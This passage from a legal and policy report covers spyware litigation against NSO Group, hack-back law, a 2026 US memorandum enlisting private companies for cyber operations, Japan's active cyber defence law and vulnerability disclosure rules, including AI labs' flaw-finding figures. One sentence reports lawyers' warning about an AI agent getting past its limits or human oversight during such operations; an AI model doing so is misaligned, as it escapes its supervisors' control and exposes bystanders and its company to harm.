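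NSO's lawyers admitted that Pegasus still collected WhatsApp messages, but said it no longer used WhatsApp's servers to install itself, so the collection was lawful and did WhatsApp no harm. Hamilton disagreed, reasoning that WhatsApp promises its users that nobody else can read their messages, so anyone else who reads them damages its business, wherever the messages are taken from. Hamilton also counted it against NSO that its head of research, when asked whether the company still put effort into getting round WhatsApp's security, had answered "this is our business".

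The injunction has two large gaps. It covers only WhatsApp, not Meta's other services, because the evidence concerned only WhatsApp. It also leaves out NSO's government customers, who were not parties to the case. A government with a working copy of Pegasus could presumably keep using it, at least until a WhatsApp update stopped it working, after which NSO could not lawfully supply a replacement.

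NSO appealed in November 2025 and asked Hamilton to suspend the injunction during the appeal, claiming "catastrophic" harm to its business (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *NSO Group appeals order requiring it to stop targeting WhatsApp*). She refused in December, partly because she thought NSO was unlikely to win (Mealey's, *Stay Of Injunction Pending Appeal Denied In Meta Fraud Suit*, 2025). NSO is contesting the liability findings, the injunction and the damages. The parties were still filing arguments in May 2026, according to *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026), a page by the Knight Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, about the brief it filed in support of liability. In August, NSO argued that it should not have to pay WhatsApp's legal fees if it won on any part of the judgment (MLex, *NSO pushes to vacate fee award to WhatsApp in US spyware litigation*, 2026).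 The Ninth Circuit does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

### Proving a case without giving away how you caught them

WhatsApp soon found the injunction hard to enforce. In June 2026 it asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt for targeting its users again. Its evidence was a statement from one Meta security engineer, who had found 23 new accounts with signs that Meta associates with NSO's testing, such as registration patterns and links to servers that NSO controls. WhatsApp would not explain in detail how the engineer had found them, because that could help vendors avoid detection. Hamilton denied the request in October (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*). She said that WhatsApp had taken "a calculated risk" by holding back detail and had not provided the clear and convincing evidence that contempt requires.

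Access Now's lawyer Natalia Krapiva said that demanding such disclosures would lead to "complete impunity" for the industry. That seems too strong, since WhatsApp won the main case, and a court can let lawyers see sensitive evidence without publishing it. A judge also can hardly punish a company for contempt based on evidence the company has no fair chance to test. But Apple had already dropped another case over the same worry. It sued NSO in November 2021 over attacks on iPhone users, then dropped the suit in September 2024, saying that continuing risked exposing "vital security information".

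### Victims outside the United States

People whose phones were hacked have done worse in American courts than the companies whose services were used in the attacks. Carlos Dada and his colleagues at *El Faro*, a Salvadoran news organisation, sued NSO in California in November 2022. Their phones had been infected with Pegasus at least 226 times between June 2020 and November 2021.

Judge James Donato dismissed the case in March 2024 under a doctrine called *forum non conveniens*, which lets a court decline a case that another country's courts could hear more conveniently. He described the dispute as "entirely foreign" because it involved Israeli software, Salvadoran journalists and Salvadoran news stories.

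The Ninth Circuit revived the case, *Lizarraga v. NSO Group Technologies Limited*, in July 2025 by two votes to one. The majority explained that one of the plaintiffs was an American citizen and two were American residents. None of the three lived in northern California, so their choice of court deserved less respect than a local resident's, but more than a foreigner's. Donato seemed to have treated them all as foreigners. He had also faulted them for not showing that California was convenient, when NSO had to show that it was not. Judge Bridget Bade dissented. She thought the claim that NSO had used Apple servers in California was speculation, and that neither side had any real connection with the district.

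After the journalists won another hearing, the California court dismissed their case again on 30 September 2026, this time reportedly for lack of jurisdiction (Smalley 2026, *Judge dismisses spyware case brought by Salvadoran journalists targeted with Pegasus*). The Knight Institute, which represents the journalists, says it will appeal (Knight Institute, *Court Dismisses Journalists' Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group*).

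Two other suits against NSO failed in much the same way. One plaintiff, an Italian-born Dutch citizen, was living in the Caribbean during the alleged attacks. The other, Hanan Elatr Khashoggi, the widow of the murdered Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi, sued in Virginia but did not adequately allege that she was there during the alleged attacks on her phone. When NSO cited these dismissals against WhatsApp, Hamilton replied that, unlike those plaintiffs, WhatsApp is an American company based in her district.

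Loujain Alhathloul's suit against DarkMatter got further because she alleged that the operators took data from her phone while she was visiting the United States. A journalist hacked at home by a government usually cannot make that claim. Most Pegasus victims are therefore left with the courts of Israel or of the country that bought the spyware, and neither looks promising.

### The French case against Amesys and Nexa

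French judges have used a different legal idea, that a vendor can be an accomplice to what its customer did to people after spying on them. In 2007 the French company Amesys agreed to supply Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya with Eagle, a system for monitoring a whole country's internet traffic. In 2011 the International Federation for Human Rights and the French Human Rights League filed a criminal complaint, alleging that Libya's security services had used Eagle to identify opponents, whom they then arrested and tortured. Nexa Technologies, which took over the product, sold a later version to Egypt, and the groups complained about that sale in 2017.

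In June 2021 investigating judges in Paris placed four managers of Amesys and Nexa under formal investigation, the stage of French procedure at which a suspect is charged but may not go to trial. Later that year they did the same to both companies, Amesys for complicity in torture in Libya and Nexa for complicity in torture and enforced disappearances in Egypt. The companies have denied wrongdoing. In 2022 appeal judges upheld the Libyan part of the case but, according to press reports, cancelled the charges against Nexa and its managers.

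Under French law, an accomplice is someone who knowingly helps another person prepare or commit a crime. France's highest criminal court interpreted this rule in September 2021, in a case about the cement company Lafarge's payments to armed groups in Syria. It held that someone can be an accomplice to crimes against humanity without sharing the criminals' aims, if they knew of the crimes and made them easier. If judges apply the same test to torture, a vendor could not defend itself by saying that it only wanted the sale.

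A charge of complicity in torture, unlike a hacking charge, does not require that anyone broke into a computer. This matters here because Eagle monitored traffic rather than hacking phones. Complicity is hard to prove because prosecutors have to show what the managers knew about the customer and connect the product with what happened to particular prisoners. Nearly ten years passed between the first complaint and the first charges.

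### Contractors who work for the American government

A company that hacks for the United States has a possible defence that NSO lacked, which comes from *Yearsley v. W.A. Ross Construction* (1940). A contractor had built dikes in the Missouri River for the federal government, and the altered current washed away part of a family's farm. The Supreme Court held that the contractor was not liable, because the government had validly authorised the work and the contractor had done what it was told. The defence fails if the government had no power to give the order or if the contractor went beyond it.

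In *Campbell-Ewald v. Gomez* (2016), the Supreme Court held that a contractor that breaks both federal law and the government's explicit instructions cannot claim the government's immunity from suit. The Navy had hired an advertising agency to text recruiting messages only to people who had agreed to receive them. The agency's subcontractor texted more than 100,000 people, including Jose Gomez, who said he had never agreed.

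A private company such as NSO does not qualify for foreign sovereign immunity, even when it acts for a state, because that immunity depends on what kind of organisation is being sued. It can still use the *Yearsley* defence, which depends on what the contractor did and who authorised it. A foreign state that is refused immunity can appeal immediately, without waiting for a trial, and NSO used this kind of appeal to delay WhatsApp's case. In *GEO Group v. Menocal*, a 2026 case about a private immigration detention centre, the Supreme Court treated *Yearsley* as a defence to liability, not an immunity from being sued, so a contractor that loses on it before trial has to wait until the end of the case to appeal.

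An American company working for a foreign government falls between the two. In 2000 another federal appeals court gave an American security firm that had followed Saudi Arabia's instructions protection similar to a contractor's. Forrest doubted that much of that reasoning survives, because the Supreme Court has said that a foreign state's immunity must come from the text of the 1976 act.

A contractor that breaks into foreign computers on an American agency's orders would have a stronger *Yearsley* defence if the agency had the legal power to attack the targets and named them in written instructions. A contractor that picked an extra target on its own initiative would be in much the same position as the Navy's advertising agency.

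## May a company hack back?

American law forbids a company to hack back, that is, to enter or damage an attacker's computers without permission in response to an attack. A government contractor can sometimes defend itself by showing that an agency validly ordered its actions, but a victim acting alone has no such order. Members of Congress have proposed several exceptions since 2017, and none has passed. In August 2026 President Trump ordered a programme in which vetted companies would hack foreign criminals under government supervision.

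### Why victims may not retaliate

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act has no exception for self-defence, and only the owner or operator of a computer can authorise access to that computer. A bank that traces its stolen files to a thief's server therefore commits an offence if it breaks in to delete them. This is usually true even if the server is abroad, because the act covers foreign computers whose use affects American commerce.

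Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency (NSA), disputed this reading in a 2012 exchange on a law firm's blog. He argued that victims keep some authority over their stolen data and may follow it onto the thief's computer. Orin Kerr, a law professor and former federal prosecutor, replied that the CFAA protects computers, so owning a file doesn't give someone the right to access the computer that holds it. Kerr's reading fits the act's wording better, and no court appears to have adopted Baker's.

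Prosecutors have shown little interest in testing the rule. *The New York Times* reported in 2010 that Google's engineers, while investigating an attack from China, had gained access to a computer in Taiwan that they suspected was the source. They found evidence there of attacks on other companies. Google faced no charges.

The Justice Department still advises victims not to enter or damage another system, even one that seems to be involved in the attack. Intruders usually work through machines they have hijacked, so that system may well belong to another victim.

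### What victims may do

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets a company monitor its own systems and run "defensive measures" on them, meaning techniques that detect, prevent or reduce a threat. The company can do the same on another organisation's systems with written consent. The definition excludes anything that destroys, disables, substantially harms or gives unauthorised access to a system whose owner has not agreed. A company may therefore block an attacker's address, divert the attacker to a decoy server or fill a folder with fake documents, but it may not connect to the attacker's computer and wipe the disk.

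Much of this would be legal without the act, since nobody needs permission to run a firewall. The act mainly gave companies certainty, particularly about wiretapping laws that could make monitoring traffic risky. But it lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025 and has since continued only through short extensions. Cooper and Chertoff (2026), in *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations*, expected the next extension to run only to 11 December 2026.

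A company can also ask a court to act against attackers. In February 2010, Microsoft sued in a federal court in Virginia against the unknown operators of Waledac, a botnet (a network of hijacked computers under criminals' control) that sent spam. The judge ordered the company that runs the .com registry to cut off more than 270 domain names through which the operators sent commands. Microsoft did not have to break into any computers, because the registry already controlled the names.

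A Virginia court approved a similar operation against the TrickBot botnet in 2020. The law firm Steptoe credits US Cyber Command with helping to eliminate 94% of the botnet's servers. Steptoe describes the court-approved operation and Cyber Command's as coordinated, though press reports at the time suggested that they ran in parallel. But TrickBot's operators rebuilt much of their network and stayed active for more than a year.

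Court approval doesn't prevent mistakes. In June 2014 Microsoft obtained a court order giving it control of 23 domains that belonged to No-IP, a company whose free service criminals had been using. Microsoft meant to block the criminals' traffic and let everyone else's through, but its servers couldn't handle the traffic and, by No-IP's count, millions of legitimate addresses stopped working. Microsoft returned the domains within days and settled with the company.

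Steptoe doubts that American courts can approve operations quickly enough or have the technical expertise to do so well. The limited reach of their orders seems a bigger problem, because a judge in Virginia can order an American registry to act, but a hosting company in Moscow can ignore such an order.

### Bills to let victims hack back

Tom Graves, a Georgia Republican, and Kyrsten Sinema, then a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, introduced the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act in October 2017. Graves reintroduced it in 2019. The bill kept the CFAA's prohibitions but gave the victim of a persistent intrusion a defence against criminal charges for entering the attacker's computer to identify the attacker, disrupt the continuing attack or study the attacker's methods.

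The victim first had to notify an FBI-led task force and wait for it to acknowledge the notice, but did not need its approval. The defence did not cover anyone who destroyed other people's data, recklessly caused injury or financial loss, endangered public safety, or intentionally broke into a computer that the original attacker had only passed through. Anyone harmed could still sue. The bill also protected the use of beacons, pieces of code hidden in a file that report its location after a thief opens it. Neither version reached a vote.

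Other members of Congress want to revive letters of marque and reprisal, which licensed private ships to capture enemy vessels. The Constitution lets Congress grant these letters, but the United States has not used them since the War of 1812. In August 2025 David Schweikert, an Arizona Republican, introduced a bill that would let the president license private citizens to seize foreign cybercriminals and their property outside the United States. Defense One (2025) reported that Trump administration officials and companies had discussed privateering contracts as a possible model for hacking operations against China.

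Privateering had a safeguard that is hard to reproduce online. A privateer had to bring a captured ship before a prize court, which decided whether the capture was lawful before anyone could sell the ship. When a hacker wipes a server, there is no seized property for a judge to inspect.

### Wrong targets, bystanders and escalation

Critics of these bills worry about attacks on the wrong target. The hackers who disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea planted clues that pointed to North Korea, but the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers. A retailer's security team has much less information than the agencies that worked out who was responsible. Supporters reply that security firms often identify attackers correctly, and that notifying the FBI would give officials a chance to object. They can also argue that a victim can stop an attack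 without knowing who is behind it, as long as it knows which machine the attack is coming from.

The computer a company traces an attack to may be a hijacked machine in a school or clinic. The 2017 bill tried to protect such bystanders by excluding intentional break-ins to intermediaries' computers. Because intruders rarely attack directly from their own machines, this would also have ruled out many of the most useful targets, and a company that obeyed the rule would often have had to stop at the first computer it traced.

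The danger of escalation is harder to judge. A company that disables a server it believes belongs to a gang might hit one that a foreign intelligence service is using, and the foreign government might blame Washington. Michael Rogers, then director of the NSA, told Congress in 2017 that he was wary of putting more gunfighters on the streets of the Wild West. Supporters reply that criminals and hostile states already attack American companies constantly and face almost no consequences. Little evidence exists to settle the argument because no major country appears to have openly let victims hack back.

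### The memorandum of 12 August 2026

The administration's position changed during 2026. Its March cybersecurity strategy promised to "unleash the private sector", which many people took as a hint that companies would be allowed to hack. Defense One (2026) found that many contractors backed the effort but were unsure where defence ended and offence began. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, denied that the government aimed to enlist companies for offensive operations, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration isn’t pushing companies to conduct cyber offense*. Five months later the president ordered a programme to enlist them for such operations.

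*Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime*, a White House memorandum that Trump signed on 12 August 2026, sets the rules. It puts the programme under the National Coordination Center, which a January 2025 order on immigration enforcement created. One director from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security run the programme together. The programme covers surveillance operations, in which a company secretly enters a system to collect information, and effects operations, in which a company manipulates, disrupts or destroys a system or its data.

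Only private American companies may join, and each must sign a contract with one of the two departments. The directors must set minimum standards for technical skill, cyber operations experience, secure premises and staff vetting, and must review each company at least once a year. The standards must accommodate small specialist firms as well as large ones. Cooper and Chertoff, both lawyers at Jenner & Block, think the most likely members are established defence and intelligence contractors and the newer small firms that specialise in offensive work.

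The companies propose the targets. They may sign commercial agreements with federal, state, local and tribal agencies and with other businesses, which pass on information about attacks they have suffered. They must tell the Center about all these agreements. A company turns the information into a proposal, which the memorandum calls an operations package. The two directors must review every package, coordinate with each other, and give the company written approval and direction before it acts.

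A victim can therefore supply evidence but cannot decide on its own to strike back. Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026) uses the popular label "hack back" for the programme, but WilmerHale's *Trump Administration Directs Establishment of Program for Private-Sector Participation in Cyber Operations* (2026) and Cooper and Chertoff describe it as closer to ordinary government contracting, which seems right.

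The target must be a foreign group that commits cybercrime against the United States, its people or its interests. It can't be an arm of a foreign state or be "wholly operated" on a foreign state's orders. The directors must assume that a group has no such tie unless clear intelligence shows otherwise.

The word "wholly" leaves many groups with official connections eligible as targets. The US Treasury said in 2019 that the leader of Evil Corp, a Russian cybercrime gang, had also worked for Russia's security service. A gang like that would probably still qualify. DiMolfetta (2026) observed in *The Russian hurdle in Trump’s new offensive cyber program* that criminal hackers in Russia are difficult to separate from the state.

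The directors may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or that would amount to a use of force or an armed attack under international law. Cooper and Chertoff point out that the memorandum leaves open whether someone more senior could approve one. If an operation targets an American or otherwise raises constitutional questions, the company must obtain any court order the law requires before the directors can approve it.

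A company must stop if it finds that it has gone beyond what the directors approved, for instance by unintentionally targeting an American or a computer in the United States. It must then carry out "minimization procedures", which normally means limiting what it keeps and shares about Americans. It must also notify the Center at once, and the Center informs the Justice Department.

The two departments may also require a company to post a bond or escrow of at least $1 million, which it would forfeit if it broke its contract. Privateers also posted bonds. The sum could matter to a firm of ten people but would be minor for a large defence contractor. The memorandum does not direct the forfeited money to anyone the company has harmed.

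### A ransomware server in the Netherlands

Suppose a criminal gang locks the files of a hospital group in Ohio, demands a ransom, and stores copies of the patients' records on a server it rents in the Netherlands. The hospital group has an agreement with a small Virginia company in the programme and gives it the network logs, which the company uses to identify the Dutch server. The company proposes a surveillance operation to enter the server and look for the gang's decryption keys, followed by an effects operation to erase the stolen records and disable the gang's software.

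The directors must then check that the plan does not interfere with other agencies' work. The FBI may already be watching the same server, hoping to arrest the gang, and erasing it would destroy the evidence. Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, expects this check to use up much of the time that hiring companies was meant to save. He said this at a seminar covered in the institute's *Inside the Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026).

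Suppose also that one member of the gang seems to have a contact in Russian intelligence. That would not rule out the operation, because one contact does not show that the Russian state runs the whole gang. But if the rented machine also ran the booking system of a Dutch ambulance service, shutting it down would be likely to injure someone, so the directors could not approve the shutdown. They could still approve copying the keys, and the company would receive written directions for that alone.

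Once inside, the company finds that the gang has been controlling the server through a hijacked computer in a dentist's office in Texas, and that the company's own tools have already entered that computer. The company must stop and report this. Cooper and Chertoff think it is unclear what the Justice Department would do next, or what remedy the dentist would have.

The written approval would also not change Dutch law, under which breaking into the server is a crime. Dutch police are experienced at seizing criminals' servers, so asking them would probably be safer and just as effective. The programme is more useful where the local police won't help, as in Russia, but a mistake about who runs the server could also be most serious there.

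### Does the law-enforcement exception cover a contractor?

The programme depends on section 1030(f) of the CFAA, which exempts any "lawfully authorized investigative, protective, or intelligence activity of a law enforcement agency", whether federal, state or local, and similar activity of an American intelligence agency. The memorandum requires the government to approve and supervise every operation so that the work counts as the agency's own. According to Cooper and Chertoff, no court has directly decided whether the exemption protects a private company.

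An agency can act only through people, and a company that follows its written directions step by step looks a lot like an extension of the agency. Courts take a similar view of searches and apply the constitutional limits on the police to a private person who searches at the request of the police.

However, section 2512, which bans secret interception devices, expressly exempts people under contract to the government. Section 1030(f) mentions only agencies, so a judge could infer that Congress meant to leave contractors out.

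A company would also have to show that the activity was lawfully authorised. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, said at the seminar that the memorandum creates no new powers and cannot override the CFAA or the surveillance laws. Federal agencies must therefore already have the power to do what they tell the company to do. They have usually had a court order or worked with foreign partners when disrupting criminal networks, so judges have rarely had to decide what they may do without either. It is also unclear whether erasing a gang's server counts as "investigative, protective, or intelligence" work, though "protective" seems the best fit.

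The Justice Department is unlikely to prosecute a company for following the department's own directions, but a later administration might take a different view of an operation that went badly. Cooper and Chertoff know of no general doctrine that gives contractors immunity from federal prosecution, and think the government would have to promise immunity in the contract or a side letter. Crowell & Moring (2026) reads the memorandum as an attempt to provide that immunity, although the memorandum never mentions it.

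A lawsuit is a more likely test. The owner of a hijacked server might sue under the CFAA, claiming that the company broke in and that section 1030(f) doesn't apply to it. Crowell & Moring note that the memorandum gives companies no protection from such claims. The outcome would depend largely on whether the company had stayed within its written directions, as it does for other contractors. State hacking laws are a separate risk. Federal officers have some protection from state prosecution for doing their duties, but it is unclear whether private companies have it too.

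Cooper and Chertoff warn that if an AI agent got past its limits or human oversight, it would be acting outside government supervision, which could expose its company to significant liability.

Some companies that take part could also lose powers they already have. Certain laws let a communications provider examine traffic on its own network to protect itself. Bailey pointed out that a provider can lose those powers when it acts as the government's proxy, because Congress did not intend them as a way around the constitutional limits on searches.

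Crowell & Moring also warn that if the gang ever comes to trial, defence lawyers could demand to know how the government obtained its evidence, and a company might have to reveal its tools and name its staff in open court. WhatsApp faced a similar problem when it tried to enforce its injunction against NSO.

### Foreign law and payment

The United States cannot protect a company from prosecution abroad. Bailey said companies that join are "buying a lot of risk without much protection". In 2009 an Italian court convicted 23 Americans in absentia, almost all of them CIA operatives, of kidnapping a cleric in Milan, even though they had been working for their government. A company with an office in Amsterdam or engineers who travel to Europe would be easier to reach than they were.

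If another country prosecuted an American company for hacking on the US government's behalf, the government's own prosecutions would weaken any complaint it made. In March 2025 the Justice Department charged employees of i-Soon, a private Chinese company, with hacking dissidents, news organisations and government agencies, often at the request of China's security services. Those targets were very different from a ransomware gang, but prosecutors did not accept that working for a government excused the hacking. A foreign prosecutor could take the same position on an American company.

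A classified operation would also be hard to explain to customers, insurers and shareholders. Bailey (2026), in *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble*, doubted that executives of companies large enough to make a difference would accept such poorly defined risks. Jen Ellis, a cybersecurity policy specialist at the same seminar, thought that cautious multinationals might prefer to subcontract the work to firms without foreign offices, but she could not tell whether the programme would allow it.

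The government has not publicly decided who will pay. Federal law generally stops agencies from accepting free services, so Cooper and Chertoff expect the government to deal with payment when it invites companies to apply. The commercial agreements might also let companies charge the victims who supply them with information. A company paid for each operation would have a reason to find as many targets as possible, and the memorandum leaves it to the directors to resist this. Leiserson had seen no budget for the programme by late August.

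The government could offer to cover contractors' losses. WilmerHale's *Trump Administration Signals Greater Private Role in Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026) notes that agencies may indemnify contractors against "unusually hazardous" risks, but that the term is undefined. It is unclear whether a foreign lawsuit over a damaged server would qualify.

### What has happened since August

The two directors had to adopt operating procedures by 11 October. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program*, reported four days after the deadline that the administration was still working to fill the programme's leadership posts and had not settled payment or protections for companies. Since the directors are supposed to write the procedures, the procedures were probably not adopted in time. By early December no adopted procedures seem to have become public,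 and no company seems to have announced joining. Some of the rules may never become public, because they have to follow a classified annex.

The administration still supports the program. Geller (2026) reported in late September, in *National cyber director defends private-sector hacking program, urges focus on security basics*, that Cairncross thought all Americans would benefit from letting businesses help the government deter cybercrime. The directors must send the White House a first report by 8 February 2027, but they are not required to publish it.

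Some senators want to use contractors against foreign states as well as criminals. The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027, reported in June 2026, would set up a pilot in which contractors gain and maintain access to foreign systems for Cyber Command. Contractors already supply the military with exploits, but only uniformed personnel may use them, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Contractors at the Keyboard* (2026). Other agencies may be less strict, since Bernsen and Bratus describe contractors who take part in hacking alongside government officials.

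The pilot would not let contractors damage anything. They would use their own infrastructure, and Cyber Command would direct the operations. Hackers can need months or years to get into a target and must then keep their access for years more as its owners repair flaws, according to Breaking Defense's *SASC advances provision to allow contractor cyber operations* (2026). Some experts put China's advantage in cyber personnel at ten to one. If contractors gained and maintained the access, soldiers could concentrate on the attacks.

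The experts who spoke to Breaking Defense disagreed about how provocative this would be. Herbert Lin of Stanford University compared gaining access to digging a tunnel under a hostile border without sending anyone through it, and left it to lawyers to decide whether that is an attack. Kurt Sanger, a former deputy general counsel of Cyber Command, thought it was more like unlocking a door without permission, a minor trespass. Gary Brown, Cyber Command's first senior legal counsel, warned that contractors who hack from their own systems could become legitimate military targets. Brown's warning seems more serious for a company deciding whether to bid, because it concerns the company's own staff and buildings.

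On 23 July the Senate withdrew a motion to take up the bill that contains the provision, the last action that BillTrack50 (2026) lists. The House and Senate must also agree on a common text, which in recent years they have often done only in December.

### Japan's government-only model

Japan has chosen to let only its own officials enter attackers' servers. Parliament passed its active cyber defence law in May 2025, to take effect in stages, with full operation planned for 2027. When a serious attack is under way or threatens, specially appointed police officers may enter the server behind it and disable what is there. The prime minister can order the Self-Defense Forces, Japan's military, to join the police against especially sophisticated attacks by foreign states.

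Companies have a supporting role, with no power to break into computer systems. Operators of essential services such as electricity, railways and banking must report attacks to the government, and telecommunications companies may have to provide data about traffic that crosses the country's borders.

The Japanese police would also need an independent commission's approval before acting against the Dutch server, except in emergencies, when they can inform it afterwards. Because the server is abroad, they must first consult the foreign minister. In the American programme, the two directors who approve an operation belong to the departments that run it, and no independent body has to agree unless the operation needs a court order.

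Japan's approach avoids most of the legal questions about contractors, though a break-in by Japanese police could still offend the country where the server is located. Its weakness is that the Japanese government has long struggled to recruit skilled people. The American programme is an attempt to get round the same shortage.

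## What must a company do with the vulnerabilities it finds?

In most countries, a company that finds a vulnerability in someone else's product has no legal duty to report it. It may tell the maker, keep quiet, or sell the information to an exploit broker. Companies that report flaws mostly follow a custom called coordinated disclosure, which no regulator enforces. China and the European Union require manufacturers to report some flaws in their own products to the authorities, and the United States has a review process that binds only its own agencies. Governments designed all three before AI models could find thousands of flaws.

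### The custom of coordinated disclosure

Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the maker privately and allows a set time for a fix before publishing the details. Publishing at once would reveal the flaw to attackers while every user was still exposed. Without a deadline, a slow maker could leave the flaw open for years.

The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which passes reports between finders and software makers, has long given makers 45 days before it publishes a flaw. Google (2010) proposed 60 days for critical flaws and moved to 90 in 2015, which became the usual deadline. When attackers are already using a flaw, some finders allow only seven days.

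The custom of giving makers a deadline to fix flaws has worked well for those with full-time security staff. Google's Project Zero (2019) calculated that 95.5% of the flaws it reported were fixed before the deadline. Many of those makers were large companies such as Apple and Microsoft, so the figure is weak evidence about software that a few volunteers maintain.

### Three state rules

The American Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) applies when a federal agency learns of a zero-day. Under the charter the White House published in 2017, the agency submits the flaw to a board with members from about ten departments and agencies, including the Defense Department, the CIA, Homeland Security and Commerce. The board weighs the flaw's value for spying and investigations against the danger to the product's users. It then decides whether the government will tell the maker or keep the flaw secret,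 and it reviews the secret flaws every year.

A contract can keep a vulnerability out of this review. In 2016 the FBI did not submit the method used to unlock the San Bernardino attacker's iPhone, explaining that it had bought the use of a tool but not the technical details. US intelligence officials have reported that the government disclosed 39 vulnerabilities in fiscal year 2023, including ten it had withheld after earlier reviews, but they did not publish how many it kept secret.

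China's rules on vulnerabilities in network products, in force since 1 September 2021, require makers to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Anyone who finds a flaw in another company's product may not normally publish it before a fix exists, and may not give unpublished details to any foreign organisation or person except the maker. The rules only encourage such finders to tell the ministry, but the ministry seems to expect it. In late 2021 Alibaba Cloud reported a severe flaw in Log4j, which is widely used open-source software, to the foundation that maintains it. The ministry then suspended the company from an information-sharing partnership for six months because it had not promptly told the ministry.

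The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report a flaw in their products, but only if they have reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it, so a researcher's private report does not trigger the duty. They must also report severe security incidents that affect their products. Most of the Act's other requirements apply from December 2027. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

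| Rule | Who must comply | What they must report | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Vulnerabilities Equities Process | Federal agencies | Newly discovered flaws that are not public | An interagency board, which decides whether to tell the maker | As soon as practicable; the maker normally hears within seven business days of a decision to disclose |
| China's 2021 rules | Makers of network products | Flaws in their own products | The industry ministry | Within two days |
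| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of products sold in the EU | Flaws in their own products that attackers are exploiting | A national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | A warning within 24 hours, details within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix |

### Does China's rule supply its hackers?

The flaws reported to the Chinese ministry usually have no fix yet, which makes them useful to state hackers. *Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 Atlantic Council paper by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, found that the ministry shares the reports with China's national cyber emergency centre. The centre's partners include a regional office of the Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian spy agency. The ministry's reporting form asked for details that would help someone write an exploit, such as where in the code the flaw is triggered.

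In its 2022 *Digital Defense Report*, Microsoft described an increase in the use of zero-days by groups based in China and said this "likely" reflected the first full year of China's vulnerability reporting rules.

Microsoft's evidence is weaker than it first seems. One of its examples, a flaw in SolarWinds file-transfer software, was under attack by July 2021, before the rules took effect. China's agencies also had other sources of zero-days, so the increase may continue an older trend. Researchers had already linked an iPhone exploit from a 2018 Chinese hacking contest to spying on Uyghurs. Cary and Del Rosso showed that spies could get the reports, but nobody has publicly traced a particular flaw from the ministry's database to a break-in.

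China can also cite a defensive purpose, since a government that learns of a flaw early can protect its own networks. The EU gives a similar reason for its rule, which has drawn the same suspicion. In 2023 dozens of security experts warned in an open letter that the EU's 24-hour deadline would create a store of unfixed flaws that governments could misuse. The EU's list will probably be much shorter than China's, because it covers only flaws that someone has already exploited.

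It seems safe to conclude that Chinese intelligence can get these reports, and it likely uses some of them. In 2025, Microsoft responded to that risk by no longer giving sample exploit code to security companies in countries that require them to report flaws to the government.

### What the labs have found

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures of the three large American developers. As of 2 November 2026, according to Anthropic:

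- Its models had produced 37,966 candidates, meaning crashes or suspected flaws that no person had yet checked.
- Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009 as real.
- Maintainers of 680 open-source projects had received 5,087 reports. Of these, 1,862 had passed the outside review, and Anthropic had sent the other 3,225 directly without it.
- Maintainers had fixed 629, or about one in eight of those reported.

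These figures imply that Anthropic held roughly 4,100 confirmed flaws that it had not reported, though the confirmed total includes some bugs that others had already found. Anthropic attributes this to limited capacity for reviewing and reporting. Many of the flaws are probably minor, and few would let an attacker into an up-to-date phone. But a private company still holds a stock of unfixed flaws that would interest any intelligence service, and no equities board reviews what happens to them.

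VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is much less favorable. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, counted only 217 findings marked as fixed and 1,654 marked as duplicates in Anthropic's public ledger. Anthropic's count of 629 fixes is probably higher because it includes fixes that maintainers released without a public advisory. VulnCheck compares its 217 with all 37,966 candidates, which is unfair because most of those never reached a maintainer. Its point about duplicates is better, because Anthropic's 94.2% rate of confirmed findings includes real bugs that somebody had already reported. Maintainers have to read these reports even though they contain nothing new to fix.

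OpenAI has concentrated on one target, the Linux kernel. *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a run in which the company's cyber model found 948 flaws in the kernel and wrote patches for them, at a cost of $1.2 million, or about $1,270 each. All 948 were local privilege escalations, which let someone who already has limited access to a machine take full control of it. OpenAI also sells a scanning tool, Codex Security. By OpenAI's count, human reviewers have marked more than 70,000 of the tool's findings as fixed. This total isn't comparable with Anthropic's 629, because customers often use the tool on their own code and can fix it themselves.

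Google gives no running total, but Silvanovich (2026) reports in *Policy and Disclosure* that the company's Project Zero team now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year.

### Shorter deadlines

Secrecy protects users only while nobody else finds the same flaw. In 2017, researchers at RAND, an American think tank, studied more than 200 zero-day exploits and estimated that outsiders would discover about 5.7% of the vulnerabilities in such a stockpile within a year. Rediscovery seems much more common now. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that the rate is rising but gives no figure. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes how, in the autumn of 2026, the security company Wiz and researchers using an OpenAI model independently found the same critical flaws in PHP, a language that runs many websites.

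Google and Anthropic both shortened their disclosure deadlines in November 2026. From February 2027, Google's Project Zero will publish a flaw 60 days after reporting it, and from January 2028 it will publish after 30 days. For reports sent from 1 January 2027, Anthropic will cut its deadline from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and to 45 for the rest.

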